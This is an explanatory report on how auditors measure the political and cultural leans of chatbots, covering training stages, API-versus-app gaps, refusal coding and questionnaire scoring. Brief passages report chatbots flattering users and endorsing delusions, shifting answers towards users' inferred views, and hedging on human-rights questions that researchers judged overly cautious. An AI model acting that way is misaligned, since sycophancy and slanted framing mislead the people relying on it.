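# Measuring the political and cultural leanings that developers give their chatbots

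## What a chatbot's political lean is, where it can come from and why it matters

Chatbots built on large language models answer political questions for hundreds of millions of people, and different chatbots can answer the same question differently. In July 2026, Timoneda's *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* put the question "So should abortion be legal?" to six language models and pressed each one twice for a straight answer. When the user had revealed nothing beforehand, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took a position in 98 percent of its answers. Its first replies averaged 6.79 on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). The models from Anthropic, Google, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek never took a position, and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI (SpaceXAI in more recent reports), almost never did.

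Auditors describe such differences in terms of engagement, which is whether the chatbot takes a position, and stance, which is the position it takes. GPT-5.5 differed from the other five in engagement, but this doesn't show whether their stances would also have differed. Measured engagement also depends on what the auditor counts as taking a position. Timoneda treats an answer that sets out both sides and endorses neither as a refusal, while other auditors would record it as balanced.

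A chatbot has a political lean if its answers systematically favor one side, measured against a stated standard. Establishing a lean requires a pattern across many questions and repeated runs. An answer can lean through what it leaves out, even if it doesn't openly endorse a side. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a chatbot's answer on the death penalty that praised abolition as fair and mentioned neither victims' families nor a possible deterrent effect. Users perceived the answer as left-leaning.

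The standard matters because the political middle differs between countries. Tax-funded health care for everyone is a left-wing proposal in the United States and existing policy in Sweden. Schaul's test for The Washington Post, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026), used American questions and found that OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) reports on some 148,000 texts that six models wrote about 107 Swedish issues. Measured against the positions of the Swedish parties, five of the six models usually ended up near the middle, and OpenAI's model stood out for how neutral its texts were. The tasks also differed (Schaul allowed each model 30 words), so the contrast does not isolate the effect of the standard. Still, a claim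 such as "GPT leans left" is incomplete unless it specifies the measure used.

An instilled lean is the part of a chatbot's lean that an investigator can trace to a developer's choice, whether or not the developer meant that choice to have a political effect. Outsiders can measure a lean directly, but they have to infer whether it was instilled, which is harder.

### The model, the assistant and the API

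People use names like "ChatGPT" and "Grok" for three different things. The model is the trained network. The assistant is the product people use, which combines the model with a system prompt (standing instructions that the company places before every conversation), search tools and filters. The API is the developer interface through which other programs query the model without the consumer app. Most auditors use the API because it lets them ask thousands of questions automatically. Timoneda also used the API or ran copies of the models locally, so despite the paper's title, its results describe models more directly than they describe the consumer apps.

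An election test from October 2026 shows how far two chatbots' political leans can diverge. Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 through their APIs whom to vote for in nearly 500 US midterm races. The prompt, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), included the instruction "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." GPT picked the Democrat 97 percent of the time and Grok the Republican 92 percent. Both models often picked against the local favourite, with GPT choosing the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts and Grok choosing the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

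The consumer apps declined to answer the same question. OpenAI emphasized this in its reply, reproduced in Сизов (2026), *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*. It said that the test used the developer API with a prompt that demanded a recommendation, and that the API does not reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. This is a fair point about the assistant, but it doesn't refute the finding about the model, which other companies use to build their own products. Parikh also reported that simple prompts could get the consumer apps to recommend candidates, and that their picks largely matched the earlier ones. If so, the apps' default refusals hide the model's lean without removing it.

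The headline percentages also depend on Convovo's decision to leave out refusals and the few picks of independents and others. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) gives the counts for the main sample of 479 races. Convovo asked each model about each race three times, for a total of 1,437 answers per model. GPT refused 313 times and Grok 375 times. GPT's 1,082 Democratic picks were 97.4 percent of its two-party picks but 75 percent of all its answers. Grok's 952 Republican picks were 91.7 percent of its two-party picks and 66 percent of all its answers.

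### Where a lean can enter

Developers build an assistant in stages, and each stage involves choices that can tilt its answers.

A developer first trains the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous collection of writing that the developer chooses. The model picks up the collection's views along with its facts and grammar. Ceren Budak, a University of Michigan researcher whom Schaul interviewed, said that such data tend to reflect the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic people. This text probably explains only part of a chatbot's lean. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) ran mock votes on the 2024 US presidential race and found that base models, which have had only this first stage of training, chose Joe Biden less often than finished models did.

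Developers next train the base model on instruction examples, which are prompts paired with good responses. Before this training, the model may well follow the question "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are common in its training text. Timoneda cites research in which 13,000 examples, or even 1,000, were enough for a model to follow instructions on subjects the examples never covered. A small set of answers written to one company's taste can therefore shape replies on political subjects for which nobody wrote an example.

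Developers then refine the model using preference ratings. In the standard method, people rank between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt from best to worst. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these rankings, and the developer adjusts the language model until its answers score highly. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, the reward model's training set held 33,000 prompts. This process can introduce a lean that nobody planned. If most raters find the case for a higher minimum wage slightly more reasonable than the case against, the model will drift towards the case for it. The company's instructions to its raters also involve value judgements. Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, which is one source of accommodation, where the model shifts its answers towards what the user seems to believe. Many developers now use another language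 model for some of the rating, which makes the link between the finished model's behaviour and any rule a person wrote even less direct.

Some developers write their rules down. OpenAI has its Model Spec, which includes the instruction "Don't have an agenda", and Anthropic has a document it calls a constitution. Raters and, increasingly, models apply these documents during training. Writing such rules requires some political judgement, because someone has to decide which questions have a right answer and which are matters of opinion. The rules also have gaps. Timoneda points out that neither the Model Spec nor Anthropic's published statement on even-handedness covers what an assistant should do once it has inferred the user's politics.

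The system prompt changes a chatbot's behaviour without any retraining. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) placed a short text before each user message to make OpenAI's GPT-3.5 liberal, conservative or neutral. They then gave all three versions the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places the respondent on an economic and a social axis. The neutral version declined to take a stance on 76 percent of the questions, the conservative version on 6 percent and the liberal version on none. The two partisan versions' positions on the axes matched their instructions. xAI's repeated changes to Grok's instructions are the best-known commercial case.

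Web search brings in material from outside the model. According to Bot Mutiny, Grok consulted nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia in the Convovo test, but a Christian conservative voter guide turned up in 39 percent of its answers, the site of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23 percent and posts on X in 41 percent. When the researchers turned search off and listed the candidates by name and party, Grok refused all three times in 441 of 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. Because the researchers changed two things at once, the comparison cannot show that search alone made the difference. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports a result in the same direction from fewer cases, with Grok declining to choose in 27 of 30 when it had no web access. Search also depends on training, because the model picks its own search terms. Parikh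 takes those choices as evidence of an implicit set of values about what matters in an election.

The last possible source of a lean is filtering. A classifier may block a request before the model receives it, or a filter may alter the answer before the user sees it. Either of these, or the system prompt, could be the reason the ChatGPT and Grok apps declined Convovo's question.

Outsiders can see only some of this. They can read the behaviour rules where a company publishes them, and they can check the sources an assistant cites. Companies usually hide system prompts from users, and using the API does not always avoid them. Convovo's researchers noticed extra, invisible instructions in some of their Grok requests, according to Begeek. An auditor can detect the combined effect of prompts and filters by comparing the app with the API, but cannot separate the two. The training text, the instruction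 examples and the ratings generally stay inside the company. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the company's system prompt and filters, but the weights do not include a record of how the developer produced them. Timoneda concludes that an outside observer usually cannot tell which step caused a given behaviour.

### Political and cultural leans, intended and unintended

A political lean concerns parties and policies, such as tax rates, health insurance and whom to vote for. A cultural lean concerns the underlying values, such as the place of religion, the shape of the family and how much deference authority deserves. The two often go together in American politics, but they can be measured separately. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a Danish project that had models respond to statements from Danish candidate tests. Instead of using a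 single left-right scale, it scored economic left and right separately from libertarian and authoritarian values. The Swedish results suggest that this separation is useful, because Grok differed from the other five models there on migration, crime and gender, which a purely economic score would miss.

Cultural leans are also easier to overlook, because people who share a value may not notice when an answer relies on it. Budak's remark about Western, educated and rich populations refers to such values, which a chatbot could reflect even if it treats Democrats and Republicans identically.

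A chatbot's political lean may be intended or unintended. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they aim for neutrality, so any lean in their models is officially unintended. Other owners have sought a lean but not fully achieved it. Musk has promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots, and Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built its model Arya "with Christian values and conservative principles". But in Schaul's test, Arya gave a left-leaning argument 12 times as often as a right-leaning one. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Grok produced more right-leaning answers than any other model, yet 40 percent of its answers were exclusively left-leaning. The article suggests this is likely because xAI trained Grok on the same data as its competitors, or even on their outputs.

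The Decoder also notes that Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, in line with Musk's public views, and infers that someone intervened on that topic. The inference is plausible, but the evidence is thin, because a single answer that matches the owner's opinion could also have come from posts on X in the training data or from chance. Change over time is somewhat better evidence. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* covers a test of seven chatbots, five mainstream and two openly political, and reports that they had not changed much as politics in Washington shifted, with Grok the only noticeable exception.

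Neutrality is also something an owner asks for. In the same Washington Post test, Google's Gemini gave both sides in 93 percent of its answers. It did so even when asked whether the United States should conquer new territory for resources, and it was the only model to make a case for conquest.

### Whether slanted answers change minds

Chatbots' political leans are a larger worry for ordinary factual questions than for voting advice, because few people ask a chatbot how to vote. Сизов cites an October 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 8 percent of Americans said they used chatbots for election information. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *'Who should I vote for?'* (2026) describes one Los Angeles County voter who faced dozens of local contests and turned to Anthropic's Claude for help. But nearly half of Americans at least occasionally use AI for news, according to a March 2026 survey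 that Schaul cites, and many more ask chatbots about history, law or economics with no thought of politics.

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested this situation in a preregistered experiment, fixing the design and analysis before collecting data. The 1,912 participants, sampled to resemble the US population, each read short summaries of two events: the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to the first ethnic studies departments. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four versions, all factually accurate. One came from Wikipedia, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the other three. For the default version, the researchers told GPT-4o only to act as a historian and teacher. For the other two, they steered it towards a liberal or a conservative framing.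 Participants then gave their views on related present-day issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Version read | Average opinion (1–5) | Effect compared with Wikipedia (Cohen's *d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

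Cohen's *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual answers, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small. All three effects were statistically significant. The default version is the most interesting because nobody had asked the model for a slant, yet it moved opinion about half as far as the deliberately liberal version did.

It is also the least secure result. When Shu and colleagues split the readers by ideology, the default version had no significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately, and a Bayesian analysis gave moderate support for no effect in those groups. This is hard to reconcile with the overall result. The effect of the liberal framing was much more consistent, with shifts of 0.18 to 0.21 points in all three groups. The conservative framing had a significant effect only on readers who were already conservative.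 The researchers suggest that the instruction to write conservatively may have worked against the model's own tendency and produced weaker text.

The design has other limits. It covers one model and two events, both protest movements, though in supplementary checks GPT-4o also tended towards liberal framing of similar events. The benchmark was Wikipedia, which has its own framing. The researchers measured opinions right after the reading. In *AI's hidden bias*, a press release on AlphaGalileo, Karell calls the effects "modest" and says they could compound for people who use chatbots often. That is a reasonable guess, but testing it would require more than one session.

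Conversation with a strongly slanted model seems to have a larger effect. Fisher and colleagues recruited 299 Americans online, about half Democrats and half Republicans, and randomly assigned them to the liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 described above, without telling them that it might be biased. In one task, participants gave their opinion on two obscure topics, chatted with the model about them and then gave their opinion again. One was a cause conservatives tend to support, such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve), and the other was one liberals tend to support, such as the Lacey Act, a wildlife law from 1900.

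On the conservative causes, Democrats who talked to the conservative version moved towards support. Their log-odds coefficient relative to the neutral version was 0.98, so the odds of a larger shift in the conservative direction were about 2.7 times as high. Republicans who talked to the liberal version moved the other way (−0.79). On the liberal causes, the conservative version moved both parties away from support (1.44 for Democrats and 1.42 for Republicans, or roughly four times the odds). The liberal version had no measurable effect on these causes, apparently because the supposedly neutral version had already moved both groups in a liberal direction. An auditor might note that a control condition can also have a lean.

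In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a split, discussed it with the model and submitted a final budget. Compared with their own first proposals, Democrats who got the conservative version of the model cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who got the liberal version raised education by an average of 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. Among Democrats with the conservative version, only the changes to education and veterans' services differed from the neutral group's at the usual 5 percent significance threshold.

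These effects are larger than any the history summaries produced, but they come from a model instructed to be partisan, with added instructions for particular topics. They provide little evidence of how far a commercial assistant's unprompted lean would move someone. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, few people hold firm views on the topics used, and Fisher and colleagues measured only immediate effects, after an average of five exchanges.

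Their result on awareness matters for policy because a common proposal is to warn users that a chatbot may be slanted. Only 54 percent of the people who talked to a partisan version recognised it as biased, and those who did shifted about as much as those who did not. The sample was too small to rule out that recognising the bias gave some protection. People who said they knew more than average about AI appeared somewhat less susceptible, but only on a few measures, and the researchers could not assign that knowledge at random, so it may not be the cause.

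## Setting up an audit: the standard of neutrality, the product tested and the treatment of refusals

Before asking a chatbot any questions, an auditor has to decide what counts as a neutral answer, exactly which product to test, and how to treat replies in which the chatbot declines to take a position. These decisions can change how slanted the chatbot appears to be.

### Choosing a standard

Suppose a country is debating a carbon tax. On a scale from 0 (no tax) to 10 (a very high tax), its right-wing party is at 1, its left-wing party is at 9, and its median citizen, with half the population on either side, is at 7. A chatbot replies that human activity is warming the planet and that a moderate tax would be sensible. The auditor places this answer at 6.

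| Standard | What the auditor compares | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint between the parties | The answer (6) with the midpoint (5) | Leans left by 1 point |
| Median citizen | The answer (6) with the median (7) | Leans right by 1 point |
| Equal treatment of both sides | The help users get when they request a case for the tax and a case against it | No lean if both are equally good, whatever the chatbot's own view |
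| Expert consensus | The factual claims with what specialists agree on | Correct about warming; no verdict on the tax |

The party midpoint is easy to work out from manifestos, but it moves whenever a party changes position. If the right-wing party softened its position from 1 to 3, the midpoint would rise to 6 and the chatbot would become neutral without changing its answers. The median citizen is probably a steadier reference, though finding one takes a good survey on every issue, and citizens can be mistaken about facts. Equal treatment doesn't require the auditor to locate a centre, but someone still has to decide which sides deserve equal help. Expert consensus can settle what causes global warming, but not how high a tax should be, because that depends partly on what people value. It can also conflict with the other standards, because an answer halfway between two parties is wrong if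 one of them rejects a well-established finding.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no standard fully escapes such problems. A moderate view is itself a political position, and silence favors whichever side is already stronger. Outsiders can't verify neutrality, because an answer's consequences are uncertain and nobody can fully know a developer's intentions. Training text and human raters introduce biases, and models answer partly at random, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer.

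This is a good argument against calling any chatbot neutral without qualification. It is a much weaker argument against auditing, because an auditor who states a standard can still measure how far a chatbot departs from it and whether a competitor departs further. Fisher, Appel and colleagues accept this, since they treat neutrality as a matter of degree and propose eight ways to approximate it. Four apply to a single answer: refusing, avoiding the question by saying something related, presenting all reasonable viewpoints, and taking a side while labelling the bias. Three apply to a whole system, and the last is a market of differently biased systems that users can choose from.

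Two of the system-level approximations contradict each other. "Uniform neutrality" requires that M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), meaning that model M answers question x roughly the same way whether it has information K or L about the user. "Reflective neutrality" has the system mirror each user's views, so its answers should differ when users' views do. A chatbot that adapts to its user in this way would therefore fail an audit for uniform neutrality but pass one for reflective neutrality.

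When Fisher, Appel and colleagues tested four models, their results also depended on the standard they chose. They wanted a balanced overview on matters of political opinion, but a direct answer on 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 68.8 percent of its answers about these rights and avoided the question in another 16.7 percent, which the researchers considered too cautious. An auditor who expected balance on every subject would have given most of those answers the top score.

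### Choosing the product

Results from the API may not hold for the app. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) discusses when auditors can test a programmable copy instead of the real chatbot. Auditors need to know which model the chatbot uses, what its system prompt contains and whether it has external filters. Outsiders often don't know a commercial assistant's system prompt or whether it has such filters. The minimum check is a small manual test of whether the copy behaves like the original.

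Auditors should check API results against the app, because the two can differ. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to the apps and APIs of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within seconds of each other. They tested seven systems on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), running every prompt five times with memory switched off. API scores were 3.4 percentage points higher on average. The rankings also changed, which is more worrying for anyone comparing chatbots. The average correlation between the API and app rankings was 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8 to 91.5 percent) but lower in the app (90.8 to 93.9). On a test of sycophancy, Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.4 points better through the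 API than in the app.

Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the app by adding publicly circulated system prompts. For the five systems with such prompts, the average size of the gap fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. None of these benchmarks measures political lean, and the researchers couldn't confirm that each company served the same model in the app and the API. But an outside auditor faces the same practical problem whatever the cause.

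The gap between API and ChatGPT results doesn't run in a consistent direction either. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues held 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, using another model to play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and support for the delusion, through the API as in ChatGPT. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in ChatGPT. An auditor therefore can't correct for the gap by adjusting API results by a fixed amount.

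When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API endpoint two months apart, its behaviour had completely reversed. Audits should therefore record the date as well as the exact version. A brand name is not enough, because models that share one can behave very differently. In *LLMs as voting advice machines*, a comparison of 12 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash refused to recommend a party in 25.0 percent of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 91.7 percent. *AI's Political Architecture* ranked Grok as the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025. About a year later, Grok 4.7 overwhelmingly picked Republicans in Convovo's test. The two tests used different methods, so they don't prove that Grok's leaning changed, but neither result supports a general statement about "Grok".

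An audit should also record which language it uses. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, covers the default consumer models of six developers in English and Spanish. It uses 15 ordinary voter questions and five adversarial ones for each state.

Repeating a question shows how much the answers vary by chance. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent each question from the user's own account four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Comparing the two answers under the same setting gave a baseline for chance variation, which a single run per setting could not have provided. A difference between the memory-on and memory-off answers is evidence that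 memory has an effect only if it exceeds that baseline.

### What the Convovo study shows

The Convovo election test illustrates most of these choices. On October 21, 2026, the researchers gave GPT and Grok only the name of each race, without a list of candidates or parties, and let them search the web. GPT picked Democrats 97 percent of the time, Grok picked Republicans 92 percent of the time, and the two agreed in fewer than 10 percent of the races.

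GPT's and Grok's picks fail two of the obvious standards. A model at the midpoint between the parties would have split its picks roughly evenly, and one that followed the median local voter would have picked Democrats in Democratic districts and Republicans in Republican ones. Refusing in every race, as the consumer apps did by default, would meet the standard of equal treatment. The standard of expert consensus doesn't apply to whom to vote for.

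The study is good evidence that the two models differ under the same demanding prompt, but weaker evidence of why they differ. Bot Mutiny reports that Grok often turned up conservative sites and posts on X, while GPT mostly drew on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. OpenAI has content deals with the last three. GPT tended to search for the candidates' positions on health care and abortion, while Grok searched for their positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. GPT sometimes looked up only the Democrat, and Grok was more likely to search for both candidates. Parikh suspects that both models searched for material to justify leans they already had.

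At the request of the news site TechCrunch, Parikh ran a 30-race test with search turned off and the candidates' names supplied. GPT picked the Democrat in 24 races and the Republican in one, and refused in five. Grok refused in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's lean is in its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and that Grok's comes from its searches.

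The conclusion about GPT is better supported than the one about Grok, because GPT's lean persisted without web access. Grok mostly stopped answering, and three picks are too few to establish what it would otherwise have preferred. Antipov (2026) points out in *Grok за республиканцев, GPT за демократов* that the sample is too small to pin down causes. Grok's requests also included hidden input, about 1,240 tokens per request by Convovo's count, and nobody has established what it contained or whether it affected the picks.

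Grok's sources may also depend heavily on the question. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, asked five models a simple, open-ended question about each of the 35 Senate races every day for the 18 days before the election, and recorded more than 15,750 answers. Grok relied on the New York Times more than any other news outlet. GPT took around a quarter of its citations from government websites and almost a fifth from candidates' campaign sites. Convovo's list of conservative sources may therefore describe what Grok retrieves when a user demands a pick, rather than what it retrieves about elections in general.

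People using the Grok app might get different sources from those Convovo recorded. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), a study of AI shopping advice, found that ChatGPT relied mainly on editorial and review sites in the app but shifted towards manufacturers and brands in the API. Gemini's sources also differed between the app and the API. This is only indirect evidence, because the study did not cover politics or Grok.

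The Princeton audit supports OpenAI's objection that Convovo's percentages do not describe what ChatGPT users see. In one of its questions, a voter concerned mainly with living costs asked which Texas Senate candidate to support. According to preliminary figures, the two judge models that scored the replies found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576. But the Princeton questions did not require the chatbot to name one candidate without hedging, as Convovo's did, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the app from that of the wording. Parikh's remaining argument is that the lean could matter in less direct conversations, such as when someone asks which election issues are most important. That is plausible, but the Convovo study didn't test it.

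*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) describes a test of seven chatbots on voting logistics in which Claude got about one question in three wrong. Anthropic raised a similar objection, saying that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the API. Innovating for the Public Good, the nonprofit behind the test, replied that it got comparable results on the web version. An auditor can prepare for this objection by running at least part of the test on both the API and the web version.

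### Coding refusals

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 replies to political questions. It refuses 80 times, takes a left-wing position 15 times and a right-wing position 5 times. An auditor who scores left as −1 and right as +1 can treat the refusals in three ways.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drop refusals | (5 − 15) / 20 | −0.50, with 75 percent of positions on the left |
| Score refusals at the midpoint | (5 − 15 + 80 × 0) / 100 | −0.10 |
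| Count refusals as an outcome | No averaging | 80 percent refused, 15 percent left, 5 percent right |

Dropping the refusals makes the chatbot look strongly left-wing on the basis of 20 replies. Even if those replies were independent, a 95 percent confidence interval for the left-wing share would run from about 51 to 91 percent. The 20 questions it answered may also be unusual. Dropping refusals is a particular problem when comparing models. In *LLMs as voting advice machines*, refusal rates ranged from 6.7 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast to 91.7 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, so dropping refusals would mean comparing almost all of Grok's replies with a twelfth of Gemini's.

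Scoring refusals at the midpoint has the opposite fault, because it can give the same score to chatbots that users would experience very differently. A second chatbot that answered every question, with 55 replies on the left and 45 on the right, would also score −0.10. A developer could also shrink the measured lean of an outspoken chatbot just by making it refuse more often. The midpoint rule treats refusals as neutral, which Fisher, Appel and colleagues dispute. Questionnaires that turn answers into a single score face the same problem whenever a model skips an item.

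Counting refusals as an outcome is the safest choice. It separates engagement (20 percent here) from stance (three to one for the left among the positions taken), and readers can calculate the other two scores from it. However, it doesn't produce a single number for ranking chatbots.

It also lets the auditor check whether the refusals favor one side. Suppose 50 of the 100 prompts had asked for an argument for a left-wing policy and 50 for an argument for a right-wing one, and the chatbot had written 15 of the left-wing arguments and 5 of the right-wing ones. It would then have treated the two sides unequally, refusing 70 percent of the left-wing requests and 90 percent of the right-wing ones, even if each refusal looked impartial on its own.

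In Convovo's case, the coding rule changes the size of the lean but not its direction. On a scale from −1 (all Democrats) to +1 (all Republicans), 林's counts give GPT a score of −0.95 if refusals and other candidates are dropped and −0.73 if both are placed at the midpoint. Grok scores +0.83 and +0.60. The summary for each race is more sensitive to the coding rule. Convovo assigned a race to the candidate the model named most often in three runs and recorded a refusal only if the model refused all three times, so one Democratic pick and two refusals would count as a Democratic race.

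Auditors also need a rule for what counts as a refusal, because a chatbot can avoid a question without openly declining to answer. For example, a chatbot asked what share of a budget should go to schools might reply with the ages of the pupils. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) examines how 14 models describe political figures. It treats outright refusal as "hard censorship" and separately records what the answers leave out, such as human rights or criminal matters.

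Refusals can also depend on who seems to be asking and on the language of the question. In *The silence of the LLMs*, Urman and Makhortykh (2025) put questions about Russia's government and Vladimir Putin to earlier versions of ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard (now Gemini) in different languages. They wanted to find out whether the chatbots' safeguards suppressed information that the Russian authorities regard as harmful. An audit today would still miss a chatbot that answers in English but refuses to answer in Russian if it tested only in English, or if it tested in both languages but discarded the refusals.

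## Questionnaires and how they are scored

Most audits of political lean use closed questions, which pair a statement or proposal with a short list of permitted answers. Closed answers are easy to count, and a strict enough prompt prevents many refusals. Auditors usually borrow the questions from tests written for people.

### The main questionnaires

The Political Compass Test has 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents can strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, but there is no neutral option. The website converts the answers into two coordinates between −10 and +10, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. SapplyValues (46 items) and 8Values (70 items) are similar online tests with more axes.

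The Pew Research Center has asked large samples of Americans its survey questions, so an auditor can compare a model's answers with those of Democrats and Republicans. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) uses 1,540 items from Pew's survey panel, along with the Political Compass and 25 items that Pew uses to sort people into political types.

Voting-advice tools compare users with parties or candidates. Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education publishes a new version of its tool, Wahl-O-Mat, before each major election. Users agree, disagree or stay neutral on a series of statements, and the tool ranks the parties by how closely their official positions match the user's answers. *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Rettenberger, Reischl and Schutera, 2024) reports that people used it more than 21 million times for the 2021 federal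 election. Smartvote, the Swiss equivalent, had 75 questions for the 2023 parliamentary election. Candidates answer the same questions, so an auditor can compare a model with individual politicians.

Models often hedge on questionnaire items, so auditors add instructions that force a choice. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) gave models Wahl-O-Mat statements and asked them to answer "Yes", "Neutral" or "No", then added "Never explain yourself!"

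### Four ways to score the answers

Suppose a survey item has four options, ordered from most liberal to most conservative. Among Democrats, 50 percent choose option one, 30 percent option two, 15 percent option three and 5 percent option four. Among Republicans, the shares are 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent. A model picks option two every time.

**Mean item score.** The auditor numbers the options on every item so that higher numbers are always more conservative, and then averages the model's answers:

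mean score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

On the example item, whose answers are numbered 1 to 4, the model scores 2.00, Democrats average 1.75 and Republicans average 3.00. The model is therefore 0.25 from the Democratic average and 1.00 from the Republican average.

The Political Compass weights its propositions, so each answer moves a coordinate by a set amount. The weights are secret, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues recovered them almost exactly in *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the website and fitting a linear model to the results. Eighteen propositions affect the economic coordinate, 43 affect the social coordinate, and one affects neither. Changing an answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic coordinate by an average of 1.11 points or the social coordinate by an average of 0.47.

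The social propositions are also unbalanced. Agreement counts towards one end of the social axis on 31 of them and towards the other end on 12. A model that always chose "strongly disagree", the first option on the list, would score 4.36 points from the centre of that axis. Debevc and colleagues corrected for this by reversing the order of the options and their labels and averaging the results.

After this correction, a model that chooses options only by their position scores at the centre, which an auditor could mistake for moderation. Gemma 3 1B, a very small Google model, scored near the centre in this way. Its answers leaned libertarian-left on half of the items, exactly the share expected by chance, compared with about 70 percent for the 27-billion-parameter version. Strong answers that cancel each other out can also produce a score near the centre, so auditors should look at the individual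 items as well as the average.

**Squared-difference agreement.** Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, codes Smartvote's four answers as 100 (yes), 75 (rather yes), 25 (rather no) and 0 (no). The agreement between a model and a party is

agreement = 100 × (1 − average of (a_model − a_party)² / 100²)

where the average runs over the questions and the party's members. Identical answers score 100 and opposite extremes score 0. Squaring makes moderate disagreements cheap. "Rather yes" and "rather no" are on opposite sides of a question, but they differ by only 50, so they score 75. This slightly favors parties whose members give moderate answers. When Barmettler used absolute differences, which would give 50 in this case, each model's ordering of the parties barely changed.

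If option one in the example is "yes" and option four is "no", the model's agreement is 90.3 with Democrats and 69.4 with Republicans. An auditor could instead compare the model with each party's average answer, which gives almost exactly 100 for Democrats and 81.9 for Republicans. The scores rise because averaging removes the disagreement within each party. Barmettler uses both versions for different analyses, and on the real data the two versions' scores differ by 3 to 8 points.

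**Distance between answer distributions.** The Wasserstein distance measures how far an auditor would have to move the model's answers along the scale to reproduce a group's answers. For an item with K ordered options, the normalised distance is

W = (1 / (K − 1)) × Σ |F_model(k) − F_group(k)|, summed over k = 1 to K − 1

where F(k) is the share of answers at option k or below.

| | Option 1 | Options 1–2 | Options 1–3 | Sum of gaps from model | Distance (sum ÷ 3) |
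|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0 | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Democrats | .50 | .80 | .95 | .50 + .20 + .05 = .75 | .25 |
| Republicans | .10 | .30 | .60 | .10 + .70 + .40 = 1.20 | .40 |

The model is closer to the Democrats, though by a much smaller ratio than the mean score suggests. It can't reach a distance of zero from either party, because it always gives the same answer and each party's members are divided. Describing a lean requires both distances, since a model that always picked option one would also be .25 from the Democrats but .67 from the Republicans.

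**Projection into a political space.** This method requires many questions and many politicians. Barmettler took the answers of 184 members of the Swiss National Council to 67 Smartvote questions, leaving out eight budget questions with a different format. Principal component analysis then found the directions along which these politicians differed most. Each direction assigns a weight v to every question, and a respondent's position along it is

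position = (x₁ − m₁)v₁ + (x₂ − m₂)v₂ + … + (x₆₇ − m₆₇)v₆₇

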